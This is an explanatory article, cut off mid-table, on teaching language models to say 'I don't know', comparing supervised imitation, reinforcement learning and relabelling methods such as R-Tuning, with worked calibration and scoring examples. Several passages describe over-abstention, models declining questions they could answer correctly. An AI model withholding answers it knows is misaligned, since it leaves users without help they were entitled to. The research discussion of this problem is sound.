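# Teaching language models to admit ignorance: imitation, feedback and interactive correction compared

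## What it means for a model to admit ignorance, and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When asked a question, it usually writes an answer even if its training contained nothing that settles the question. In that case, the answer tends to be fluent, specific and false. Most researchers call this hallucination, but some prefer confabulation, a clinical term for producing a false answer or memory without intending to deceive and without realizing that one doesn't know. Researchers have tried several ways of training models to write "I don't know" instead, but they disagree about which ones work, partly because they measure different things.

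In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

The model could instead have hedged its guess ("possibly 15 June, but I'm not sure") or abstained by writing that it did not know. Researchers disagree on whether a hedged guess counts as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer but treats it as a spectrum that includes partial abstention. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) counts any answer that the model tags "unsure" as an abstention. *Can Language Models Learn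 When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) accepts only the exact string "IDK", so a hedged wrong date would count as an error. The same reply can pass in one experiment and fail in another, which makes abstention rates from different papers hard to compare.

### The stages of training

A chatbot comes out of several stages of training, and each could in principle teach it to guess or to abstain.

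Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The objective includes no separate check on whether a statement is true.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage people mean by "imitation", developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers word by word. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, write the loss as −log p(ĉ | x), where x is the input and ĉ the example answer. The loss shrinks as the model puts more probability on that answer, and it contains no term for what the model would have written by itself.

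Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's comparisons of answers. In the classic version, a separate model learns from these comparisons to score answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. The language model then writes answers, and training shifts it toward those that score highly.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the predicted preference with an automatic check. In Yaldiz and colleagues' version, an answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. "I don't know" therefore scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

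*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes this order as typical. It points to Tülu 3, an open family of models whose makers released a checkpoint after each stage, so outsiders can see what each stage changed.

### Three things that go by the name of calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and a model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. For a language model, though, "confidence" could mean any of three things.

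A model can signal its confidence in three ways. The first is token-probability confidence, the probability the model assigns to the answer it writes. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of the probabilities of each token given everything before it, often adjusted for length. The second is stated confidence, in which the model writes "I am 80% sure" or picks a phrase such as "almost certain". The third is the decision to abstain, which gives no number but separates the questions the model will answer from those it won't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that these signals are not interchangeable, and that a model can be well calibrated in one and badly in another. Users normally see only the text, so good token probabilities help them only if something turns those probabilities into words or abstentions.

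Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured answer probability, stated confidence and abstention in the same four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, none of them recent). They gave each model 1,000 factual questions with four answer options and recorded the probability of the option it chose, rescaled to fit accuracy on a separate set of questions. In another pass, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

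Models' stated confidence correlated with their token probabilities at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but each measure helped predict when a model would abstain, even after accounting for the other.

The link also seems to be causal, at least in Gemma, the only model whose internals the researchers altered. They raised or lowered its confidence by adding a vector to its internal activations. Moving from the lowest confidence setting to the highest cut abstentions from 66.5% of questions to 7.0%, but accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. So Gemma's abstentions depend on something like internal confidence, which is only loosely related to whether its answers are correct.

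Studies disagree about which of the two numerical signals is better calibrated. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), an early study, reported that the confidence ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2 stated when prompted was better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with less than half the calibration error, once the prompt also asked for several candidate answers and the researchers rescaled the results.

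*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tests how the text before an answer affects the answer's token probability. Kim and Kang kept each model's answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on whether it was right fixed, and changed only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In eight of twenty combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower calibration error. The main tests used small open models, but the effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. A claim that one signal is better than the other is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports exactly where the token probability was read.

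### Calibration and discrimination

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give no hint of which answers to trust. Suppose two invented models give the same replies to ten questions, six right and four wrong. Model A attaches 60% confidence to every answer. Model B attaches 95% to each of the six right answers and 80% to each of the four wrong ones. The three most common measures rate them like this:

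| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.35 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers. Model A has one group with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Model B has a gap of 0.05 on six answers and 0.80 on the other four, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.35. The result depends on the grouping. If all of B's answers go into a single group running from 80% to 100%, average confidence is 89% and accuracy is 60%, so ECE drops to 0.29. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of groups.

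AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so it scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. Model B gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one, so it scores the maximum of 1.

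The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, which makes it a useful summary, but it can't show which of the two is responsible for a poor score. Models A and B fail in opposite ways yet get nearly the same score. Terven and colleagues also point out that an improved Brier score doesn't by itself show improved calibration.

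B's fault is much easier to repair than A's. Anyone with a record of B's past answers could learn that its "80%" means "wrong" and relabel the scale. Terven and colleagues make a similar repair, using 500 held-out questions to fit a curve that turns a raw score into a probability. No relabelling can help A, because its confidence contains no information about individual answers. When some form of training is said to "damage calibration", a rise in ECE alone may therefore reflect a change in the scale that is easy to undo, whereas a fall in AUROC means the model's confidence has lost information. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense nevertheless rate AUROC as less useful for deployment, since a user who reads "80%" has no record to correct it with. They are right about that user, but a developer can collect such a record.

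The gap between the measures also appears in real data. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE because a model that always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy gets a perfect ECE. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three confidence signals whose ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to separate statistically. One signal, a measure of behavioural consensus, had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy varied far more between its high and low scores. The pooled figures came from a different set of questions for each signal, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

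Model developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in nine technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They present the check as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The earlier GPT-4 report did include calibration results.

### When an answer is worth giving

Abstention needs its own measures, including coverage (the share of questions a model answers) and selective risk (the error rate among those answers). Either is easy to game on its own. A model that answers three of ten questions, all correctly, has a selective risk of zero and a coverage of 30%. If it would have got six of the ten right when forced to answer them all, then three of its seven abstentions were on questions it would have answered correctly, which is called over-abstention.

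To trade the two off, someone has to say how bad a mistake is. Terven and colleagues use a rule with one adjustable number, τ (tau), between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one costs τ, and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ.

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than τ. At τ = 0.85, a right answer gains 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85, so the model should answer only if it has a better than 85% chance of being right. At τ = 0, the scoring rule reduces to accuracy. Wrong answers lose no points, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

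Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write the same rule differently, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of τ/(1 − τ) for a mistake. Dividing the first version by 1 − τ gives the second. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (Their 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which is a slip.)

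The rule assumes that the model's confidence is its real chance of being right, so a poorly calibrated model can lose points by following it. If τ is 0.75 and the two invented models act on their stated confidence, Model A, which is 60% confident in every answer, abstains on everything and scores 0. Model B answers everything, because it is 80% confident even in its wrong answers, and scores 6 × 0.25 − 4 × 0.75 = −1.5. It does worse than a model that never answers, despite having perfect discrimination. With a cutoff of 90%, Model B would give only the six right answers and score +1.5.

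Models' scores can change greatly with the value of τ. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* counts unattempted questions separately from wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two small models on it. Per hundred questions, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and abstained on 1, while GPT-5-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and abstained on 52. o4-mini is two points ahead on accuracy, but at τ = 0.5 it scores −25.5 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −2. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0, higher than either model. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody had told either model the penalty for a wrong answer.

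Telling models the scoring rule doesn't fully solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues included the rule in the question for four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). The models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so they were answering questions when the rule favored abstaining.

Abstaining more is not always an improvement either. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it answered 43.4% of them and got 69.1% of those right, so skipping more than half the questions raised its accuracy by only about five points. Under the scoring rule, abstaining at this rate scores higher than always answering only if τ is above roughly 0.6. The prompt had encouraged caution by warning that some questions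 might have no correct option, though all of them did.

### Not knowing and not knowable

Some people know Kalai's birthday even though a model may not, but other questions can't be answered by anyone, at least as asked. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give after a vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. Nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight. Their benchmark also includes questions that rest on a false premise, questions with no agreed answer, and questions that leave unclear what the person wants. Wen and colleagues also distinguish properties of the query from limits of the model's knowledge. They add human values as a separate ground for abstaining, which covers refusing harmful requests rather than admitting ignorance.

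The word "abstention" covers both cases, but success in one is weak evidence of success in the other. On AbstentionBench, models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but caught almost none of the cases in a medical set where key details were missing. A model can spot a missing weight by reading carefully, but to recognize that it may be misremembering a birthday, it needs some access to how reliable its memory is.

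The difference matters for labeling training data. A question with a missing detail is unanswerable for every model, so a person can label it "abstain" once and reuse the label. The right label for the birthday question depends on the model, because the date may appear many times in one model's pretraining data and never in another's. The line between the questions a model can answer reliably and those it cannot is called its knowledge boundary, and finding it requires testing that model.

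An and Xu use a simple method, calling a question "known" if the model answered it correctly before the new training and "unknown" if it did not. This definition is workable but crude, because a lucky guess gets a question labelled known and a slip gets one the model knows labelled unknown. On a four-option test, a model guessing at random would be right a quarter of the time. These labelling errors also affect the results of papers that report how well a model "recognises its knowledge boundary".

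### Three questions to ask of a training method

Training methods are usually named for the mathematics of the update, which leaves out most of what matters for teaching a model to admit ignorance. For that purpose, it is more useful to classify them by whose outputs they train on, what the training signal contains, and whether that signal depends on the model's own success. Training on the model's own outputs is called on-policy, and training on outputs from another source is called off-policy.

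| Method | Whose outputs? | What does the signal contain? | Does it depend on this model's success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers written by others | Someone else's | A text to copy | No |
| SFT on labels made by grading the model | Usually someone else's text, chosen after the model has tried the question | A text to copy: an answer or "I don't know" | Yes |
| RLHF | The model's own, in the classic version | A score for how much people would like the answer | Only as far as the people judging notice errors |
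| RLVR | The model's own | A score for right or wrong | Yes |
| Interactive correction | The model's own, plus the reply to it | Information about what was wrong | Yes |

Interactive correction, in the last row, means training in which a teacher or user responds to the model's own answer. The response can give more information than a score, which would only mark 15 June as a bad answer. For example, the teacher or user can say that the date is in autumn, or that the model had no basis for naming a date.

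The first two rows are both supervised fine-tuning. Both minimise the same loss and train the model to copy text, but the most important difference here is whether the examples depend on what that model knows. R-Tuning, a well-known method of the second kind, first checks which questions the model gets right and builds its examples from the result. Its "I'm not sure" examples therefore reflect what this model knows, while "I don't know" answers written for another model would teach it to over-abstain wherever it knows more than that model.

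Other methods are also hard to classify. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release. They used ordinary supervised learning, but on 8,000 of the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong, which is the kind of information RLVR uses. An and Xu use reinforcement learning, but their main reward doesn't check the answer against the truth. Their method samples ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and rewards the model for writing "sure" when its answer belongs to a large group and "unsure" when it belongs to a small one. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times would get that reward for writing "sure", so they add a second reward for correctness.

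An experiment that compares "SFT" with "RL" may therefore change the source of the outputs, the content of the signal and the signal's link to the model's knowledge at once, and possibly other things too. In the comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues, SFT trained the model to produce the final choice directly, while RLVR let it write out its reasoning first, so any difference in confidence between the two could come from the reasoning as well as the reward.

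## The argument that imitating correct answers teaches a model to guess

Supervised fine-tuning on answers written by others takes no account of what the model knows. In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that this makes it harmful even when every example answer is correct. Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, expanded on the argument in an essay that April. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, call the idea a common conjecture and cite versions of it from 2021 onward.

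### The argument

According to The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model as holding something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning how to use that graph. Suppose one fine-tuning example asks "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact, so the example only teaches it to give answers it has. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the pretraining data never mentioned that film, the example teaches the model to supply a title without any basis for it.

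Goldberg (2023) sums up the argument as "supervised training teaches the model to lie". He restricts it to questions that draw on the model's own knowledge, so it doesn't apply to summarising a text that the user supplies or to writing a story. When the training data includes a question the model can't answer, he sees two possible results. The model may memorise the answer, which is harmless but of little use, since developers want it to handle questions outside the training set. Or it may generalise and learn to answer new questions even when it doesn't know the answer.

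The argument needs three premises:

1. The people who write the examples know things the model doesn't.
2. Training on their answers teaches a general habit of answering, and not only the facts in the examples.
3. The trainer can't tell which answers the model already knew, and so can't remove the harmful examples.

Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds", which is too strong, because whether a model memorises or generalises is an empirical question. One can prove only a narrower claim about which answer the training loss favours.

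Take Kalai's birthday again. Let x be the question, a an answer, and h the fact that the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't. The model can't see h, so the best it can do at imitating the demonstrator is to average over the possibilities:

p(a | x) = Σₕ P(h | x) · P(a | x, h).

A demonstrator who knows a person's birthday always writes the date. A model trained to imitate these answers, but with no information about the birthday, therefore minimises its expected loss by assigning a probability of about 1/365 to each day of the year and none to "I don't know". When it samples an answer, it picks a date at random and states it as confidently as if it had looked it up. In a bandit problem where only the expert can see which lever pays out, a model that imitates the expert likewise guesses a lever.

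In this ideal case the token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since the model gives each date a 1 in 365 chance and is right about that often. The failure is that the model writes a date without hedging or abstaining. The training loss doesn't reveal this failure because it is already as low as this model can get it.

### Demonstrators who know less, and models that copy models

The same averaging can also teach a model to withhold answers it knows. Suppose an annotator honestly answers "I don't know" to 30% of chemistry questions, and the model could have answered nearly all of them. A model that imitates this annotator will write "I don't know" to roughly 30% of chemistry questions, including many it could have got right. Schulman also warned that badly matched examples can teach a model to withhold information. The same annotator can make a model abstain too often in chemistry and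 guess in film history. Leading models now recall more facts than any individual annotator, so withholding is probably a bigger share of the problem than it was in 2023.

Schulman and Goldberg both worried about small models trained on the output of large ones, a popular method at the time. The usual example was Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model. Schulman predicted that a small model trained this way would learn to follow instructions but would also hallucinate more, because the large model's answers would draw on facts the small one had not learned. Goldberg added that the small model may also learn to abstain on questions that it could answer but the large model could not.

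Newer studies of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, offer partial support. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) notes that a teacher model has a distribution of plausible responses to each prompt, but the student is usually trained on only one sample from it. The students in its experiments consistently had narrower distributions than their teacher. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines prompts that students answered correctly before distillation and incorrectly afterwards. On factual questions, the students usually failed by confidently inventing answers, and often at least one of sixteen samples was right even though the majority vote was wrong. However, the study attributes these failures to overconfidence that the students copied from the teacher, which had acquired it through reinforcement learning, whereas Schulman's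 prediction would hold even for a teacher that wasn't overconfident.

### How often the examples go beyond the model's knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues measured the gap between a dataset and a model. They used EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions built from Wikidata, and PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had had no fine-tuning. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they took the model's top answer and sixteen random samples, which makes 170 attempts per question, and sorted the questions into four categories:

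| Category | Result of the attempts | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The top answer is always right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The top answer is sometimes right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The top answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | No attempt is right | 36% |

The last category included the question "Where is Benedict located?" The correct answer is Hubbard County, but the model's answers were Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. So for this dataset, the model didn't know over a third of the correct answers. A larger model would know more of them, but it is safe to assume that demonstrators know things the model doesn't for any dataset that contains obscure facts.

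The categories also expose a weakness in the usual form of the argument. PaLM 2-S was already guessing about Benedict before fine-tuning, though it had first seen four examples of answered questions. Fine-tuning on correct answers therefore can't have created the habit. At most, it strengthens the habit or misses the chance to replace it with another.

### Does the habit of answering spread to new questions?

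The most direct test of the premise about habits comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Their hypothesis is that a model which can't work out the right response to each unfamiliar training example can still lower its loss by learning one response that does reasonably well across all of them. They call this a "blind guess" and define it as

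P_unf(y) = argmin_P Σ L(P(y), sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, L is the training loss, and sᵢ is the supervision for example i: a target text in supervised fine-tuning, a reward function in reinforcement learning. P_unf doesn't depend on the question. Kang and colleagues predict that the model will fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar too.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, and TriviaQA, which asks for short free-form answers. They measured familiarity by testing the model before fine-tuning. A TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of twelve sampled answers were wrong. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the negative log-likelihood of the correct option was above 0.36, meaning the model gave it a probability below about 70%. "Unfamiliar" is a loose label, since it includes questions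 on which the model already favored the correct answer.

Each comparison varied only the supervision on the unfamiliar examples, except for one TriviaQA control that assigned its "I don't know" labels at random.

| Training | Supervision on unfamiliar examples | Behavior as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, MMLU | Target answers spread evenly over A–D | Approached an even spread over A–D |
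| Supervised, MMLU | Half B, half C | Approached half B, half C |
| Supervised, TriviaQA | Correct answers | More and more wrong answers |
| Supervised, TriviaQA | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
| Supervised, TriviaQA (control) | "I don't know" on a random subset of all examples | "I don't know" at about the same rate throughout |
| Reinforcement learning, both sets | Right +2, wrong −3, abstaining −3 | More and more guesses |
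| Reinforcement learning, both sets | Right +2, wrong −3, abstaining 0 | More and more abstentions |
| Reward model, both sets | Only correct responses, labelled 1 | Predicted high rewards, even for wrong responses |
| Reward model, both sets | Only incorrect responses, labelled 0 | Predicted low rewards, even for right responses |

The B-and-C result is the clearest because no sensible strategy for answering exam questions favors those two letters, so the model must have learned the preference from the unfamiliar examples. It showed the preference only on unfamiliar questions and still favored the correct option on familiar ones.

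The random control is the most important result for teaching abstention. It had as many "I don't know" labels as the run in the row above it, but they were unrelated to what the model knew. The model learned to say the phrase but not when to say it. Only labels that matched what the model didn't know taught it to abstain when it didn't know the answer.

Kang and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA experiments with Mistral 7B and saw the same pattern. They present the results as curves and bars, with few exact figures, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Both models are small and old. The researchers also didn't fine-tune a model on familiar questions alone, which would have shown how much guessing remains without the unfamiliar ones. A lot would probably remain, because such a dataset also contains no abstentions, so the model wouldn't learn an alternative to guessing.

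### Errors on facts the model used to know

Gekhman and colleagues went on to fine-tune PaLM 2-S on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. The model learned those examples much more slowly than the ones it already knew. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of them and they did almost no harm. After fifty passes it had learned them all, and accuracy on new questions had dropped. A linear fit describes the trade:

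accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned).

When half the data is unknown, learning all of it lowers accuracy by about four percentage points, which matches the observed fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training data, with a smaller coefficient of −3.0. A model trained only on Unknown examples answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% by the end of training.

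This study measures a different effect from the one Schulman predicted, although people often cite it as confirmation of his argument. He predicted that models would invent answers to questions they can't answer, whereas the drop that Gekhman and colleagues found is mostly in questions the model could answer before. They suggest that both effects come from a learned habit of answering without grounds. The spread to unrelated questions is consistent with that explanation, but also with new facts overwriting old ones.

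Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations against each other in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, to place invented locations in real countries. Some locations had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds trained the model to answer questions about places it had never encountered, so if a general habit of answering were the cause, both should have reduced its accuracy on real places equally. With a million new facts, accuracy on known facts fell 39 points from its peak when the locations had name-like labels, and no more than 4 when they had random identifiers.

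At 10,000 facts, the loss rose from 2.1 points for pure identifiers to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the invented names resembled real cities more closely in the model's internal representations. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference between similar entries in memory. In their main experiment with real facts, they kept supervised training but added a penalty for drifting from an earlier snapshot of the model's output probabilities. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

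This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't refute Schulman's prediction. Kaplan and colleagues scored only facts that the model had known, and didn't count guesses on questions it couldn't answer. A habit of guessing could also be narrower than they assume. If a model learns to make up countries for names like "Loc_fcfb46ee", there is no strong reason to expect it to do the same for Milan.

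Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, examined a model's internals as this kind of damage occurred. They invented 3,000 people with birth years, death years, universities and fields of study, and controlled which of them appeared in the model's training data before fine-tuning. When all the fine-tuning examples for one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. The model also paid less attention to the person's name and relatively more to the rest of the question. This looks much like Kang and colleagues' blind guess, because a model that attends to "What major did … study?" and neglects the name will produce a plausible major for anybody.

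In Dang and colleagues' experiments, the damage depended more on similar wording than on similar meaning. Training on unknown people lowered scores by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording and a different meaning, but by only 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning and different wording. Finishing the training with a batch of known facts, a fifth of the total, brought accuracy on the invented people close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same facts into the rest of the data helped less.

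### Finding out what the model knows

Goldberg's case against supervised learning depends heavily on the claim that "we don't know what the model knows". That fairly described how companies collected data in 2023, when annotators wrote answers without consulting the model, but data doesn't have to be collected that way. The 170 attempts per question are a fairly accurate way to find out what the model knows. Whatever Gekhman and colleagues trained the model on, it never answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly afterwards.

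With that information, a trainer can drop the unknown examples or change their labels. Gekhman and colleagues tried relabelling them "I don't know", a form of fine-tuning on model-specific labels. With half the training data relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of test questions at the early stopping point and got 61.8% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered didn't fall with further training. But it also declined some questions it could have answered correctly, since correct answers came to about 36% of all questions, against 43% for the model that answered everything. According to the same paper, the makers of Llama 3 used these findings to align their instruction examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

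The computation required is a real obstacle, since categorising the full dataset took more than 15 million runs of the model. The method also needs short answers that a program can compare with a reference. Gekhman and colleagues leave open how to handle longer text such as a biography, which mixes known and unknown facts in the same paragraph. Methods that need less computation are appearing. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes one that finds the boundary of a model's knowledge without extra training. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) estimates how well the model knows each fact and weights the fine-tuning examples accordingly. It reports about the same accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning and better expression of uncertainty on unknown questions.

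Information about which questions a model should answer also seems to survive ordinary fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes a model that became much less willing to admit ignorance after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. A simple classifier could still use the model's internal activations to separate questions the model should answer from those it shouldn't, and a little further training restored much of the lost honesty. The test questions came from FalseQA, a collection built around false premises, so the result is stronger evidence that a model can detect a faulty question than that it can recognise when it doesn't know a fact.

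So the argument holds against imitating examples collected without regard to what the model knows, but not against imitation in general.

### Is reinforcement learning required?

Goldberg drew the stronger conclusion that "we must use RL training" for questions that call on the model's knowledge. He reasons that a model scored on its own answers will sometimes guess correctly, but most answers it makes up will be wrong. In the long run, low scores should push it toward relying on what it knows, or abstaining. He defines reinforcement learning broadly, as any method that uses an external scoring function. This narrows his disagreement with the relabelling experiments, which also begin by scoring the model's answers. Both approaches need a record of where the model succeeds and fails.

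Kang and colleagues' two reward schemes show that scoring answers doesn't necessarily discourage guessing. Both give 2 points for a right answer and deduct 3 for a wrong one, so a model with probability p of being right earns 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average by answering. If abstaining also loses 3 points, any guess with some chance of success is worth making. If abstaining loses nothing, answering is better only when p is above 0.6. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining only under the first scheme. That scheme has the same flaw as a plain correctness reward. Goldberg saw the need for something like the second scheme. He suggests high scores for right answers, medium-low ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors, and warns that this is hard to get right.

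He also concedes a more basic difficulty. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes, so a model that never writes "I don't know" will never be rewarded for it. A small chance of writing it may not be enough either. If a model abstains once in a thousand attempts and training samples sixteen answers per question, only about 1.6% of questions will produce at least one abstention. Goldberg proposes starting with supervised training on "I don't know" answers, then switching to reinforcement learning.

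Schulman also proposed using examples to teach a model the phrases for expressing uncertainty, challenging a premise or admitting an error, and then using feedback to teach it when to use them. Kang and colleagues followed this order in their reinforcement learning runs. Before using any rewards, they trained the TriviaQA model to write "I don't know" 40% of the time and the correct answer 60% of the time, and the MMLU model to abstain half the time. Their results therefore don't show what reinforcement learning would have done with a model that hadn't already learned to abstain.

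Feedback on long answers can also reward guessing, the problem it is meant to fix. Schulman noted that the people who compare answers often lack the information to check them, and that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but not by how much. A reward model is also a fine-tuned language model with gaps in its knowledge. If its training data gives good marks to claims it can't verify, it learns to give good marks to unfamiliar claims.

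Kang and colleagues tested this on biographies and on plots of films and books, scoring each true fact +2 and each false one −3. They trained one reward model on answers written by GPT-3.5 and another on answers from Llama 2 7B, the model that both reward models were built from. Llama 2 7B is usually wrong about unfamiliar subjects, so claims about those subjects mostly had low scores in the second reward model's training data. Only the first reward model greatly overestimated the quality of answers on unfamiliar subjects. Language models trained with the second produced far fewer false facts than those trained with the first, and about as many true ones.

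The improvement came from giving fewer details. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the model with only supervised fine-tuning set the story in a "fictional town of Eastport, Maine" and named the two sisters and the actresses who play them. The model trained with the cautious reward described the film as a story about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

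## Teaching a model to say "I don't know" by example

Imitation best teaches a model to admit ignorance when the trainer fits each example to what the model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues did this by changing the label to "I don't know" for questions the model didn't know the answer to. The best-known version of the method is *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which later papers commonly use as a baseline.

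### R-Tuning, step by step

The trainer starts with a set of questions and their correct answers, and then:

1. puts every question to the model before any fine-tuning
2. compares the model's answer with the correct one
3. labels the question "certain" if they match and "uncertain" if they don't
4. rewrites the target text to fit the label
5. fine-tunes the model on the rewritten examples with the ordinary imitation loss.

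In the main version, step 4 keeps the correct answer to every question. It adds a line asking whether the model is sure it answered accurately from its own knowledge, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". In an alternative version, an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer to each uncertain question. Later work usually uses the alternative, with "I don't know" as the target.

The main version, unlike the other, still trains the model to write answers it doesn't know. For Kalai's birthday, the model would learn to write the right date and then "I am unsure", so on a similar new question it will probably make up a date and add the same warning. Some of the definitions of abstention described earlier would count this hedged guess as an error.

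Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant, R-Tuning-U, that doesn't grade the answers. It samples ten answers to each question and computes their entropy,

u = −Σⱼ p(aⱼ | q) ln p(aⱼ | q),

where p(aⱼ | q) is the share of the ten samples that gave answer aⱼ. If all ten agree, u is 0, and if all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". As with An and Xu's confidence reward, a consistently repeated mistake counts as knowledge. The fixed share is also a problem, because half of the questions get "I am unsure" even if the model knows nearly all of them. Yet R-Tuning-U scored higher than the graded version in eight of twelve comparisons. Ten ungraded samples may simply carry more information than one graded answer.

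### Where to draw the line

Suppose an invented model answers each of these questions ten times:

| Question | Right answers out of ten |
|---|---|
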